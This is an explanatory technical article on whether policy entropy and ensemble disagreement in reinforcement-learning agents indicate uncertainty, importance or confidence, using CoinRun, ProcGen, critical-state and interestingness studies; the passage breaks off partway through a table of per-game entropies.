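# Interpreting policy entropy and ensemble disagreement as signals of internal state in reinforcement learning agents

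## What policy entropy and ensemble disagreement measure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers compute two numbers from such agents, policy entropy and ensemble disagreement. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Ensemble disagreement measures how much several models' outputs differ on the same input when each model has been trained separately on the same task.

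Policy entropy and ensemble disagreement are both used in training, but many researchers also read them as signs of the agent's internal state. They take a spread-out policy to mean that the agent is unsure, or wide disagreement to mean that it has never met this situation before. Some go further and read the numbers as signs of importance or even feeling. These readings are hard to check in an agent that only outputs button presses, so judging them requires knowing exactly what the numbers measure and what else can change them.

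### One small game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

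The agent here is the neural network that steers the character. The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the character is, how fast it is moving, and where the enemies and the coin are. The agent receives only an observation of that state, a 64-by-64-pixel image. It then takes an action, such as jumping or moving right, and the game advances by one step. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and during training the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

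Reward measures how well things are going right now, while the value function estimates the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from a given state onwards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Since CoinRun has just one reward, a state's value is close to the chance of getting the coin, slightly discounted for delay. *Understanding RL Vision*, a close study of one trained CoinRun agent, used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90 percent as much as one collected immediately. Robots that plan ahead often also rely on a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. The usual CoinRun agent doesn't have one.

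"State" can also mean the agent's internal state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this state, which the agent updates with each observation and its policy uses to choose an action, from the state of the world, much of which may be hidden. The usual CoinRun network has no memory, so its internal state is whatever its layers compute from the current image. People who interpret entropy or disagreement are trying to infer that internal state from the outside.

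CoinRun is now part of ProcGen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each game's levels from random seeds, so researchers can train an agent on 200 levels, for example, and test it on levels it hasn't seen. All 16 games share the same 15 discrete actions, even if some are redundant in a given game. CoinRun's standard generator still places the coin at the far right of every level.

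### Policy entropy

For an agent in state *s*, with a probability π(*a*|*s*) for each action *a*, the entropy is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats, and an action with probability zero contributes nothing. If four actions have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the most likely action contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23, for a total of 0.94 nats. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

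| Probabilities of the four actions | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of equally likely actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |

With ProcGen's 15 actions the ceiling is ln 15, or 2.708 nats.

Entropy does not depend on which action has which probability. An agent that jumps a chasm with probability 0.7 and one that walks into it with probability 0.7 have the same entropy, if the rest of the probability is distributed the same way. Researchers often report a single average for a whole run of play, which loses more information. With four actions, an average of 0.94 could come from a policy that is mildly undecided in every state, or from one that gives every action equal probability in two thirds of the states and is completely certain in the rest.

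The training method also affects entropy directly. Cobbe and colleagues train their agents by default with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Clipping removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, often 20 percent, though it doesn't strictly limit the change (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Schulman and colleagues also include an optional entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random so that the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on the first thing that works.

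In the ProcGen settings the entropy bonus has a weight of only 0.01, but it can still matter when two actions have nearly equal values. In a one-step decision where one action is worth 1.00 and another 0.99, the best policy without a bonus always takes the better action and has zero entropy. With a bonus of 0.01 per nat, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its value divided by 0.01. It takes the better action about 73 percent of the time and has an entropy of 0.58 nats. If the gap between the values widens to 0.10, the better action takes practically all the probability again. The agent knows everything about this decision, so the entropy comes from the bonus and the narrow gap. Real PPO training only roughly approaches such an optimum, but the bonus pushes the policy in the same direction. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap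 Measure?*, lists this effect among the reasons why high entropy alone cannot show that an agent has failed to learn.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job from different starting points or on different samples of the data. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe two common sorts in reinforcement learning, ensembles of value functions and ensembles of world models. The usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, write it for *K* members with predictions μ₁ to μ_K and average μ as

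$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)^2$$

Suppose three value functions receive the same CoinRun image and output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.7, the deviations are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and the variance, which is the mean of the squared deviations, is about 0.047. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.22 and has the same units as the values. Another trio that outputs 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 has almost the same mean but a variance below 0.0001. Unlike entropy over a fixed set of actions, ensemble disagreement has no general upper limit, and its size depends on the units of whatever the models predict. A disagreement of 0.05 between value functions therefore can't be meaningfully compared with one of 0.05 between world models.

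The spread can be read as ignorance because the members' outputs scatter where training data are thin and the starting weights still have an influence. Plentiful data force the members towards the same output whatever weights each one started from. But members that agree can still be wrong, as when all three value functions output 0.70 and the character then runs into a saw. Ensemble size is also a practical problem, because every extra member is another network to train. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026), a study of world models for robots, uses three members, and a variance computed from three numbers is only a rough estimate.

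### Ignorance and chance

Disagreement is supposed to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data cannot reduce it. Charpentier and colleagues note that a region of high epistemic uncertainty may be worth exploring because the agent can learn something there, while a region of high aleatoric uncertainty may offer only a noisy sensor or a dangerous gamble.

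*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's expected error on an input into two parts. The aleatoric part is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, and the rest is the model's regret, the extra error it makes because it lacks knowledge. For an idealised Bayesian learner scored by squared error, the variance across the models that remain possible given its data exactly equals the expected regret. An ensemble of a few neural networks only approximates that learner. In some ensembles, each member also estimates the aleatoric part, so the total variance can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. There is no such equation for policy entropy. It describes a choice between actions, and an agent can predict the outcome of every action perfectly and still choose evenly among them.

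Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random for most purposes but predictable to better than chance for someone who knows the coin's full physical state. The original CoinRun game painted the character's speed into a corner of each picture, and the ProcGen version does not. ProcGen's rules are deterministic, so whether the character is rising or falling is a fact of the game. A network that receives one still picture may have no way to tell, so for that network the direction is much like a coin toss. A network that receives two successive pictures can learn to tell. Khan and Šiljak state the general rule that a quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs acts as irreducible noise for that model, even if it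 is reducible in principle.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of epistemic uncertainty either. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, compares definitions based on disagreement, on how many models remain possible, and on how much training data lie near the input, and finds that they can give conflicting answers in the same case. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that people also mistake a model's own uncertainty for a measure of its accuracy.

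### Unfamiliar situations and how to score a detector

A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those the agent trained on. For example, a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along would be out-of-distribution for an agent that has only ever found the coin at the end. Researchers often test an uncertainty signal by checking whether it is higher in such situations, and they usually score it with the AUROC. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) describes the AUROC as the probability that a positive case, here an unfamiliar situation, gets a higher score than a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the signal tends to be lower in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

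Suppose entropy is 0.9 and 1.4 in two unfamiliar situations, and 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 in three familiar ones. Pairing each unfamiliar situation with each familiar one gives six pairs. The unfamiliar situation has the higher entropy in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. This score depends only on the order of the entropy values, so it doesn't determine what threshold should trigger an alarm or how many false alarms would follow.

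A high AUROC for novelty detection is also weaker evidence than it seems that a method measures what a model knows. The best possible novelty detector depends only on how common an input is among unfamiliar situations relative to familiar ones, not on whether the model would get it wrong. A model may handle a new background correctly but fail on an old one. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen uncertainty methods on image datasets in which many people had labelled each picture, which let them estimate regret directly. The methods ranked differently on novelty detection than on regret, and some pairs swapped places almost completely.

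### Three links

A claim such as "the entropy rose because the agent saw that it was in danger" conflates three links that each need their own evidence: between entropy and the agent's internal state, between that state and the world, and between entropy and success at the task.

Linking a signal to an internal state requires looking inside the network or intervening on it. *Understanding RL Vision* did both for the value function. The agent's value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step, and tracing the output back to a hidden layer showed that the network had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. The researchers also tested their interpretation of that layer by editing the weights to blind the agent to saws. Over 10,000 levels, deaths by saw rose from 0.37 percent to 12.76 percent, while deaths by enemies barely changed. The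 blinding was only partial, since making the saws invisible to the original agent raised the figure to 32.20 percent. Even so, these results are far better evidence about an internal state than the shape of a curve.

The phantom coin also shows that a signal can accurately reflect an agent's internal state and still be wrong about the world. The jump in value matched what the network had computed, but there was no coin. It is more dangerous when an agent fails to represent something that is there. If an agent has no representation of saws, its entropy may stay low as it runs at one, and nothing about the saw would make the members of an ensemble disagree if they all lack that representation. Low entropy and low disagreement would then be accurate measures of the internal state but would not indicate the danger.

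Policy entropy also doesn't measure how well an agent performs its task. Keshari notes that a high-entropy policy may be a legitimate way to play and that a low-entropy policy may still play badly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end were tested on levels where it was elsewhere. They tended to miss the coin and continue to the end, apparently because they had learned to move right rather than to the coin. Such an agent could put nearly all its probability on one action at every step and never earn the reward.

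### What else could move the number

An agent's policy entropy may rise sharply as its character nears a chasm for several reasons. The usual explanation is that the agent has had too little experience of similar chasms. Another is that the choice of action now affects future reward more or less than it did before. The structure of the task may also raise entropy regardless of what the agent knows, for example because some information is hidden or several buttons do the same thing. Finally, the training method may be responsible, through the entropy bonus, the length of training or, for an ensemble, the way its members came to differ.

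Missing inputs are hardest to spot because the measured value tends not to change. Khan and Šiljak point out that the case for ensemble disagreement rests on a usually unstated assumption that novelty in the world will appear in the model's input. For example, a floor that has become slippery looks the same in a photograph, so disagreement among models that see only images may not rise.

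## Explaining agents to people: low entropy read as importance and as confidence

Some researchers use policy entropy to explain an agent to the people who supervise it. Nobody can check what a self-driving car would do in every possible situation, so an explanation has to focus on a few moments worth looking at. Entropy is an easy way to choose them because it requires only the policy's output. Researchers disagree about whether low entropy means that the choice of action matters a great deal or that the agent is confident.

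### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, started from the idea that most of a robot's choices make little difference. A car on an empty highway can speed up slightly or drift a little to one side, and the journey ends the same way. If the car in front brakes hard, it has to slow down at once. They call a situation like this a critical state, and they define a policy's critical states as those where its entropy falls below a threshold *t*:

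$$C_\pi = \{\,s \mid H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) < t\,\}$$

Before deciding whether to use the robot, a person looks at some of these states and at what the policy does in them. The person has reason to refuse if the list includes a state where nothing is at stake, shows the wrong action in a critical state, or omits critical states such as red lights. Someone who accepts the robot anyway should take control in situations that seem critical to them but not to the policy. This approach assumes that low entropy shows what the agent has learned to treat as important.

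### Why low entropy can mark a choice that matters

The assumption fails for an agent that only maximises reward, because its best policy has zero entropy even where the choice barely matters, and nearly every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, or SAC, a method from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*. SAC is a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward plus entropy:

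$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]$$

The temperature α sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. PPO's entropy bonus rewards randomness only in the current state, whereas a maximum-entropy agent also plans for the entropy it will have later.

A decision with a single step shows what this does to the policy. Let *Q*(*a*) be the reward for action *a*. The agent chooses probabilities that maximise the sum of π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) plus α times the entropy, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

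$$Q(a)-\alpha\,(\ln \pi(a)+1)-\lambda=0$$

where λ is the same constant for every action and enforces the sum. Solving for π(*a*) gives the rule behind the earlier example of PPO's entropy bonus:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\alpha}}$$

With two actions, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on the gap between their values divided by α. The table uses α = 0.5, and the agent knows both rewards exactly in every row.

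| Rewards of the two actions | Probability of the first action | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 and 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The first two rows support Huang and colleagues. The agent acts at random when the choice makes no difference and becomes more decisive when it does.

In longer tasks, the optimal policy keeps the same exponential form, but *Q* also includes the entropy the agent expects to collect later, as Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. Suppose two actions lead to the same reward, but one leads to a state with ten equally good moves and the other to a state with only one. Ignoring discounting, the ten moves are worth an extra α ln 10, or 1.15, so the agent takes that branch 91 percent of the time. Its entropy is 0.30, lower than in the first row of the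 table, where a wrong choice loses a full point of reward. A method that uses an entropy threshold would therefore rank the harmless choice as more critical.

### Rescaled rewards

In the third row of the table, multiplying the rewards by ten takes the entropy from 0.37 to practically zero, although the agent has learned nothing new. The formula depends only on the ratio of *Q* to α, and the *Soft Actor-Critic* paper notes that the temperature can always be replaced by scaling the reward. A designer who gives ten points for a coin instead of one, without changing α, gets an agent that seems much more certain.

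A fixed threshold therefore means little outside the task and settings it was chosen for. Ranking states by entropy within a single policy is safer when there are two actions, because a larger gap between their values always gives lower entropy. With three actions, rescaling the rewards can change the ranking. Suppose the actions are worth 1, 1 and 0 in one state, and 0.3, 0 and 0 in another. At α = 0.5 the entropies are 0.89 and 1.05, so the first state, where a mistake loses a full point, ranks as more critical. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the entropies to 0.69 and 0.03, which reverses the order. The first state's entropy stays high however large the rewards become, because its two best actions remain equally likely.

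### Using values instead

Huang and colleagues offer a second definition that avoids some of this. It uses the action-value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. A state is critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions. In words, acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. The two three-action states score 0.33 and 0.20, or 3.3 and 2.0 after rescaling, so the order holds. The threshold still depends on the units of reward.

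In practice they found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy may learn to exploit features of its environment to raise its entropy. Their example is action clipping. Steering commands in their driving simulator must lie between −1 and 1. If a policy draws its commands from a normal distribution, the simulator cuts any draw above 1 back to 1. A distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.42 nats, the same as one with a mean of 0, because a normal distribution's entropy depends only on its standard deviation. But about 98 percent of its draws exceed 1, so the car nearly always steers as far as it can in one direction, even though the policy's entropy suggests indecision.

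He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, studied this effect in a simulated walking body with 80 muscles. The PPO policy sent 89 percent of its muscle commands to within 5 percent of a limit. Removing the randomness still left 84 percent there, because most of the curves were centred outside the permitted range. They then replaced clipping with a smooth squashing function and varied only the entropy term. When the term rewarded entropy before squashing, 71 percent of commands were near a limit, compared with 30 percent without an entropy term and 19 percent when it rewarded the entropy of the executed action. SAC normally uses the executed action, so Huang and colleagues may not have run into exactly this effect. Anyone who reports entropy for continuous actions still needs to specify where they measured it.

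Explanations of this sort are now often based on values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats critical states as an established way to summarise a policy and traces the importance measure to work by Clouse in 1996. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) scores each state by the difference between its best and worst action-values and assembles the top-scoring states into a video. It was still the baseline in the user studies in *From Actions to Words* (2025) and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025).

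Entropy remains the fallback when action-values are unavailable, as in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024). That paper describes its importance score as negative entropy, but its printed formula is ordinary entropy. Taken literally, the formula would rate states as most important where the policy is closest to choosing at random.

Action-values are still the agent's own estimates. If a car has learned nothing about pedestrians, its estimates for braking and for driving on may be nearly equal at a crossing, and the crossing would not be on the list under either definition. Huang and colleagues rely on a person to notice that it is missing.

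### What people made of critical states

In their first user study, Huang and colleagues tested whether people do notice. They divided 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk among six conditions. Everyone first judged six positions from the video game Pong and agreed that only two were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. Five groups then saw a set of critical states, which was either correct or contained one planted error. The sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95 percent of the time. Finally, participants returned to the six positions and decided whether they would take control from the policy.

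Participants who saw a wrong action in the set trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each question). A missing or superfluous critical state did not significantly lower these ratings, and it produced only a weak tendency to take control more often (p = 0.11). That is a poor result for a method that depends on people spotting omissions, although the groups averaged only 12 people. Nearly half of those who saw a flawless set still took control in a critical position that the policy could handle.

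The second study used real driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other had mastered. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies through ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute recording. To choose the critical states, the researchers took the most critical 10 percent of states from 10,000 time steps, grouped similar ones and showed the most critical one from each group.

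People who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while those who saw random states or the recording did not. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy, so the method raised trust even in the worse policy, though by less. The study used only one pair of policies, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises.

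Neither study tested low entropy. The researchers built the Pong sets by hand, and for the driving study they split the steering range into 200 actions and used the value-based definition. The results are decent evidence that people benefit from seeing consequential moments, but they don't show that low entropy identifies those moments.

### The same number as confidence

Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio of the research institute SRI International read low entropy as confidence. They build toolkits that scan an agent's behaviour for "interestingness", meaning anything that might help a person judge where the agent is competent. In Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, the toolkit scores each moment on up to seven dimensions. For a choice among *n* discrete actions, one of them is

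$$\text{Confidence}=1-2J,\qquad J=\frac{H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))}{\ln n}$$

*J* is the entropy as a fraction of its maximum, so Confidence runs from −1 for a uniform choice to 1 for a certain one. Low Confidence is supposed to identify good moments to ask a human for guidance, or parts of the task where the agent needs more training. The three decisions in the earlier table would score about −0.05, −1 and 1, even though the agent knows everything about all three. The second gets the lowest possible score, although no action there would be a mistake.

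The toolkit has a separate measure for lack of experience, called Familiarity. It needs an ensemble of *K* models that each predict the next state, and it averages the distance *d* between their predictions:

$$\text{Familiarity}=1-\frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d(s^i_{t+1},s^j_{t+1})$$

Familiarity is 1 when the models agree completely, and 0.73 when three models' predictions lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 apart. The lowest possible score is −0.33 for three models and approaches −1 only for large ensembles, so a given score means different things in agents with ensembles of different sizes.

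Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent in each of three environments and recorded 1,000 runs of each agent. In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Hopper, it drives the joints of a one-legged robot. The third environment was a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent achieved its main objective in 36 percent of runs. Only the Hopper agent had the ensemble that Familiarity requires.

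Hopper was the best performer, but its average Confidence was only −0.8, even though its Familiarity was close to 1. The researchers' explanation, that moving the foot has little effect in mid-air, is more sensible than concluding that the agent was extremely unsure what to do in situations it knew very well. Confidence in the foot joint was lowest in mid-air and peaked at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump. Similarly, they attribute the Breakout agent's low Confidence to the paddle's movement mattering only when the ball arrives. Both explanations concern how much the action matters, which is how Huang and colleagues read entropy. The Hopper agent was also trained with SAC, which directly rewards entropy, so its training probably lowered the score further.

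*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022), which used an earlier version of the toolkit, explained low Confidence differently. Its StarCraft agent had high Confidence when commanding aircraft and low Confidence when commanding tanks, and the paper concluded that the agent had not learned well what to do with the tanks. That may be right, since the agent tended to wander around after capturing them. But perhaps little that it could do with the tanks at that point would have changed the outcome. Training the agent more on the tanks, or forcing different orders and comparing the results, would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports neither test.

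The 2022 toolkit also has a score for importance, Riskiness, which is meant to show how much depends on choosing the right action. Sequeira and colleagues write that the best way to compute it would be to take the difference between the best and worst action-values. Their agent did not learn action-values, so they used the gap between its two highest action probabilities. Riskiness and Confidence are therefore computed from the same probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that they will usually be similar. Across the seven groups into which the researchers sorted the runs, the two scores' averages never differ by more than 0.13, and their correlation is above 0.99. The two scores provide only one piece of evidence, but a user who sees both rise might think that the agent has recognised a dangerous moment and is sure how to handle it.

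### Showing people certain and uncertain moments

The 2022 and 2023 papers both acknowledge that they include no user study. The researchers had run one for an older toolkit. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) uses a corresponding measure, "execution certainty", which is also based on normalised entropy. They computed it from how often the agent had taken each action over 4,000 games, half of them from training. Indecision early in training could therefore lower the score for a state that the agent had since mastered.

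The study used Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river to reach a lilypad. One agent played well, and another could see cars from too far away and became overcautious. The designers penalized the third so heavily for drowning that it never crossed the river. The analysis covered 77 of 82 recruits, who watched short videos of all three agents and judged how good each was and where it needed practice. The study selected the clips using 11 methods, which included choosing the agents' most certain moments, their least certain moments or a mixture of the two.

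For the good agent, the researchers compared people's ratings of how much help it needed with how many lives it lost, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete divergence. Showing people only moments when the agent was certain gave a score of 0.41, showing only uncertain moments gave 0.37, and showing a mixture gave 0.04. For the agent that feared water, every method scored at least 0.98. The researchers concluded that no single selection method gave people a correct picture of every agent. Low entropy alone was a poor guide to competence, even when people could watch what the agent did.

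### When the two readings come apart

Importance and confidence coincide when an agent has correctly learned the values of its actions and one action is much better than the rest. Otherwise, one or both readings can be wrong. The table assumes a maximum-entropy agent with two actions, whose policy follows its estimated values.

| Situation | Entropy | "This matters" | "The agent is sure which action is better" |
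|---|---|---|---|
| One action is much better, and the agent has learned which | Low | Right | Right |
| Both actions are equally good, and the agent has learned this | High | Right that little is at stake | Misleading, since there is nothing to be unsure about |
| One action is much better, but the agent's estimates are equal | High | Wrong, since a lot is at stake | Right that the agent is unsure |
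| One action is much better, and the agent has learned the wrong one | Low | Right | Right, but the agent is mistaken |

The third row is the most worrying for a list of critical states. An agent that can't tell which way to swerve has high entropy, so the state never appears on the list. Reading entropy as confidence would flag the state, but it would also flag the second row, where no one needs to intervene. In the fourth row, neither reading gives a warning. Language models often produce such cases. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) reports that about half of their incorrect responses had below-average entropy.

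Action-values help distinguish some of these cases. A gap between the estimates means that, by the agent's estimates, the choice matters, and disagreement among separately trained value functions could reveal that the estimates are unreliable. Entropy depends on the estimated gap, the temperature and the number of good actions, and nobody can recover these from the entropy alone.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

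More recent work has used entropy in both ways, and one group has reversed the link with importance. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train language-model agents to answer questions by searching the web. They treat high entropy as a sign of a critical state, reasoning that an agent, like a person, hesitates over decisions that affect the outcome. To test this, they resampled the agent's action in 294 states from 70 tasks and measured how much the final reward varied. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome. The critical states had higher entropy (p = 0.002), with an effect size equivalent to an AUROC of 0.71.

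Shen and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Huang and colleagues because the two groups define importance differently. Shen and colleagues draw the alternative actions from the agent's own policy. Suppose one action earns 1 and the other 0. If the agent chooses evenly, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.50. If it takes the better action 99 percent of the time, the standard deviation falls to 0.10, although a mistake would lose just as much reward. A decision that the agent has mastered therefore scores as unimportant, and part of the correlation with entropy is built into the measure. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) avoids this by weighting every action equally, which gives 0.50 in both cases. The policy-based measure suits Shen and colleagues, who want to know where more training could change the outcome, but it would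 be a bad way to warn a passenger because it can give a low score to a decision where a mistake would be serious.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) treated importance and confidence separately and tested whether confidence adds anything to importance. They scored each state by the gap between its best and worst action-values, with or without multiplying by one minus normalised entropy as a measure of confidence, and ranked whole runs by their average score. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs earned an average reward of 117 with the value gap alone and 121 with confidence included. Multiplying by a measure of closeness to the goal gave 207. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, including confidence made the selection slightly worse. The test measured how well each score identified good runs, so it doesn't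 settle whether entropy measures confidence, but it gives little reason to add entropy to an importance score.

Calibration is a more direct check, which compares stated confidence with how often the agent succeeds. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) did this for two small controllers that choose how to assemble the material given to a language model. The controllers' average probability for the option they chose was 0.0014, while they succeeded in 64 and 58 percent of episodes. With so many options, each can have a tiny probability even if many would work. The paper concludes that these probabilities can't be used to decide when to call a human unless someone recalibrates them first. It tested action probabilities rather than entropy, but entropy is calculated from the same distribution, so it can also suggest low confidence when many options would work.

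New methods still equate low entropy with confidence. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) uses one minus policy entropy as part of a score for how far an agent can do without reward feedback. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) again uses a temperature to turn action-values into probabilities, and calls one minus their normalised entropy the agent's confidence. When this confidence is low, the agent gives more weight to short-term value estimates. For two actions whose values differ by 1, the confidence is 0.47 at a temperature of 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.05. An agent with two equally good long-term plans would also count as unconfident and give more weight to short-term estimates.

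*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) uses high entropy only to choose which points in a run to test. Its training method, RAIL, tries a different continuation from each chosen point and judges the point by what happens. The paper acknowledges that this can miss low-entropy states where the policy is confidently wrong, but trying every state would take too much compute.

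## ProcGen games: entropy spread over actions that do the same thing

Sequeira and Gervasio's Confidence score divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of actions, which treats every action as a separate option, but many of the 15 actions shared by ProcGen's games aren't separate options. Each action is a combination of buttons, according to ProcGen's page on the Python Package Index, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, and Cobbe and colleagues let some actions do nothing in certain games. An agent that is certain it should go left may have three actions that move it left, and using all three raises its entropy and makes it look undecided.

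Keshari measured how much of the entropy in trained agents comes from such duplicates. The study covers eight ProcGen games, with six PPO agents per game (three random seeds for each of two network designs). Each agent trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels, and Keshari tested it on levels from a separate set of 100.

### Finding the duplicates

Keshari collected 400 states per game from random play and tried all 15 actions from exact copies of each state, following each action with four do-nothing steps. Two actions are equivalent in a state if the images, the rewards and the end of the episode match over all five steps. Repeating an action from the same copy always gave the same outcome, so any difference in outcome between two actions came from the actions themselves.

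The four extra steps help because a single picture can leave out part of the state, such as the character's speed in CoinRun. Two actions could look identical at first and differ only once the character has moved.

The number of distinct actions ranged from 4 in FruitBot, where a robot steers through gaps and collects fruit, to 11 in StarPilot, a spaceship shooter. In FruitBot and in Miner, a game about digging for diamonds, the three leftward moves have the same effect, as do the three rightward moves. In most of the games the special-action keys do nothing.

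This is unusually direct evidence, because Keshari observed what every action would have done instead of inferring it from the agent's behaviour. But it covers only what the buttons do, because Keshari did not look inside the networks to see whether the agents represent the three leftward moves as one.

### Splitting the entropy in two

Once the equivalent actions are known, raw entropy splits exactly into two parts. Let *C* be the class of equivalent actions that the agent's action *A* belongs to. The probability of an action is the probability of its class times the probability of that action within the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over actions gives the chain rule for entropy:

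$$H(A)=H(C)+\sum_c p(c)\,H(A\mid C=c)$$

*H*(*A*) is the raw entropy, and *H*(*C*) is the merged entropy, computed after summing the probabilities of equivalent actions. The last term is the average entropy within the classes.

An agent that always goes left, choosing equally among three identical buttons, has a raw entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but a merged entropy of zero. Another agent goes left 60 percent of the time and right 30 percent, choosing equally among three identical buttons for each direction. It stands still the other 10 percent, using a single button. Its raw entropy is 1.89 nats, of which 0.90 is merged entropy and 0.99 comes from the choice between identical buttons.

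The probabilities of actions that do the same thing have to be added together before entropy is calculated. Dividing raw entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct actions isn't enough. Miner has five distinct actions, so the entropy of a choice among them can be at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The Miner agents' raw entropy is 2.09 nats, so the division gives 1.30, which is above the maximum of 1 for a normalized entropy.

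### How many games still look undecided

Researchers sometimes take high entropy after training as a sign that an agent hasn't settled on a way to play. To examine this interpretation, Keshari classed entropy below 2.0 nats as low and above 2.3 nats as high, and flagged every game whose entropy wasn't low. The returns in the table are average scores on the unseen levels, with the agent sampling actions from its policy. The merged entropies use the equivalences that hold in each state.

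| Game | Distinct actions | Raw entropy | Merged entropy | Share of raw entropy on equivalent actions | Agents' return | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 11 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 37% | 18.35 | 1.67 |
| BigFish | 9 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 33% | 2.82 | 0.84 |
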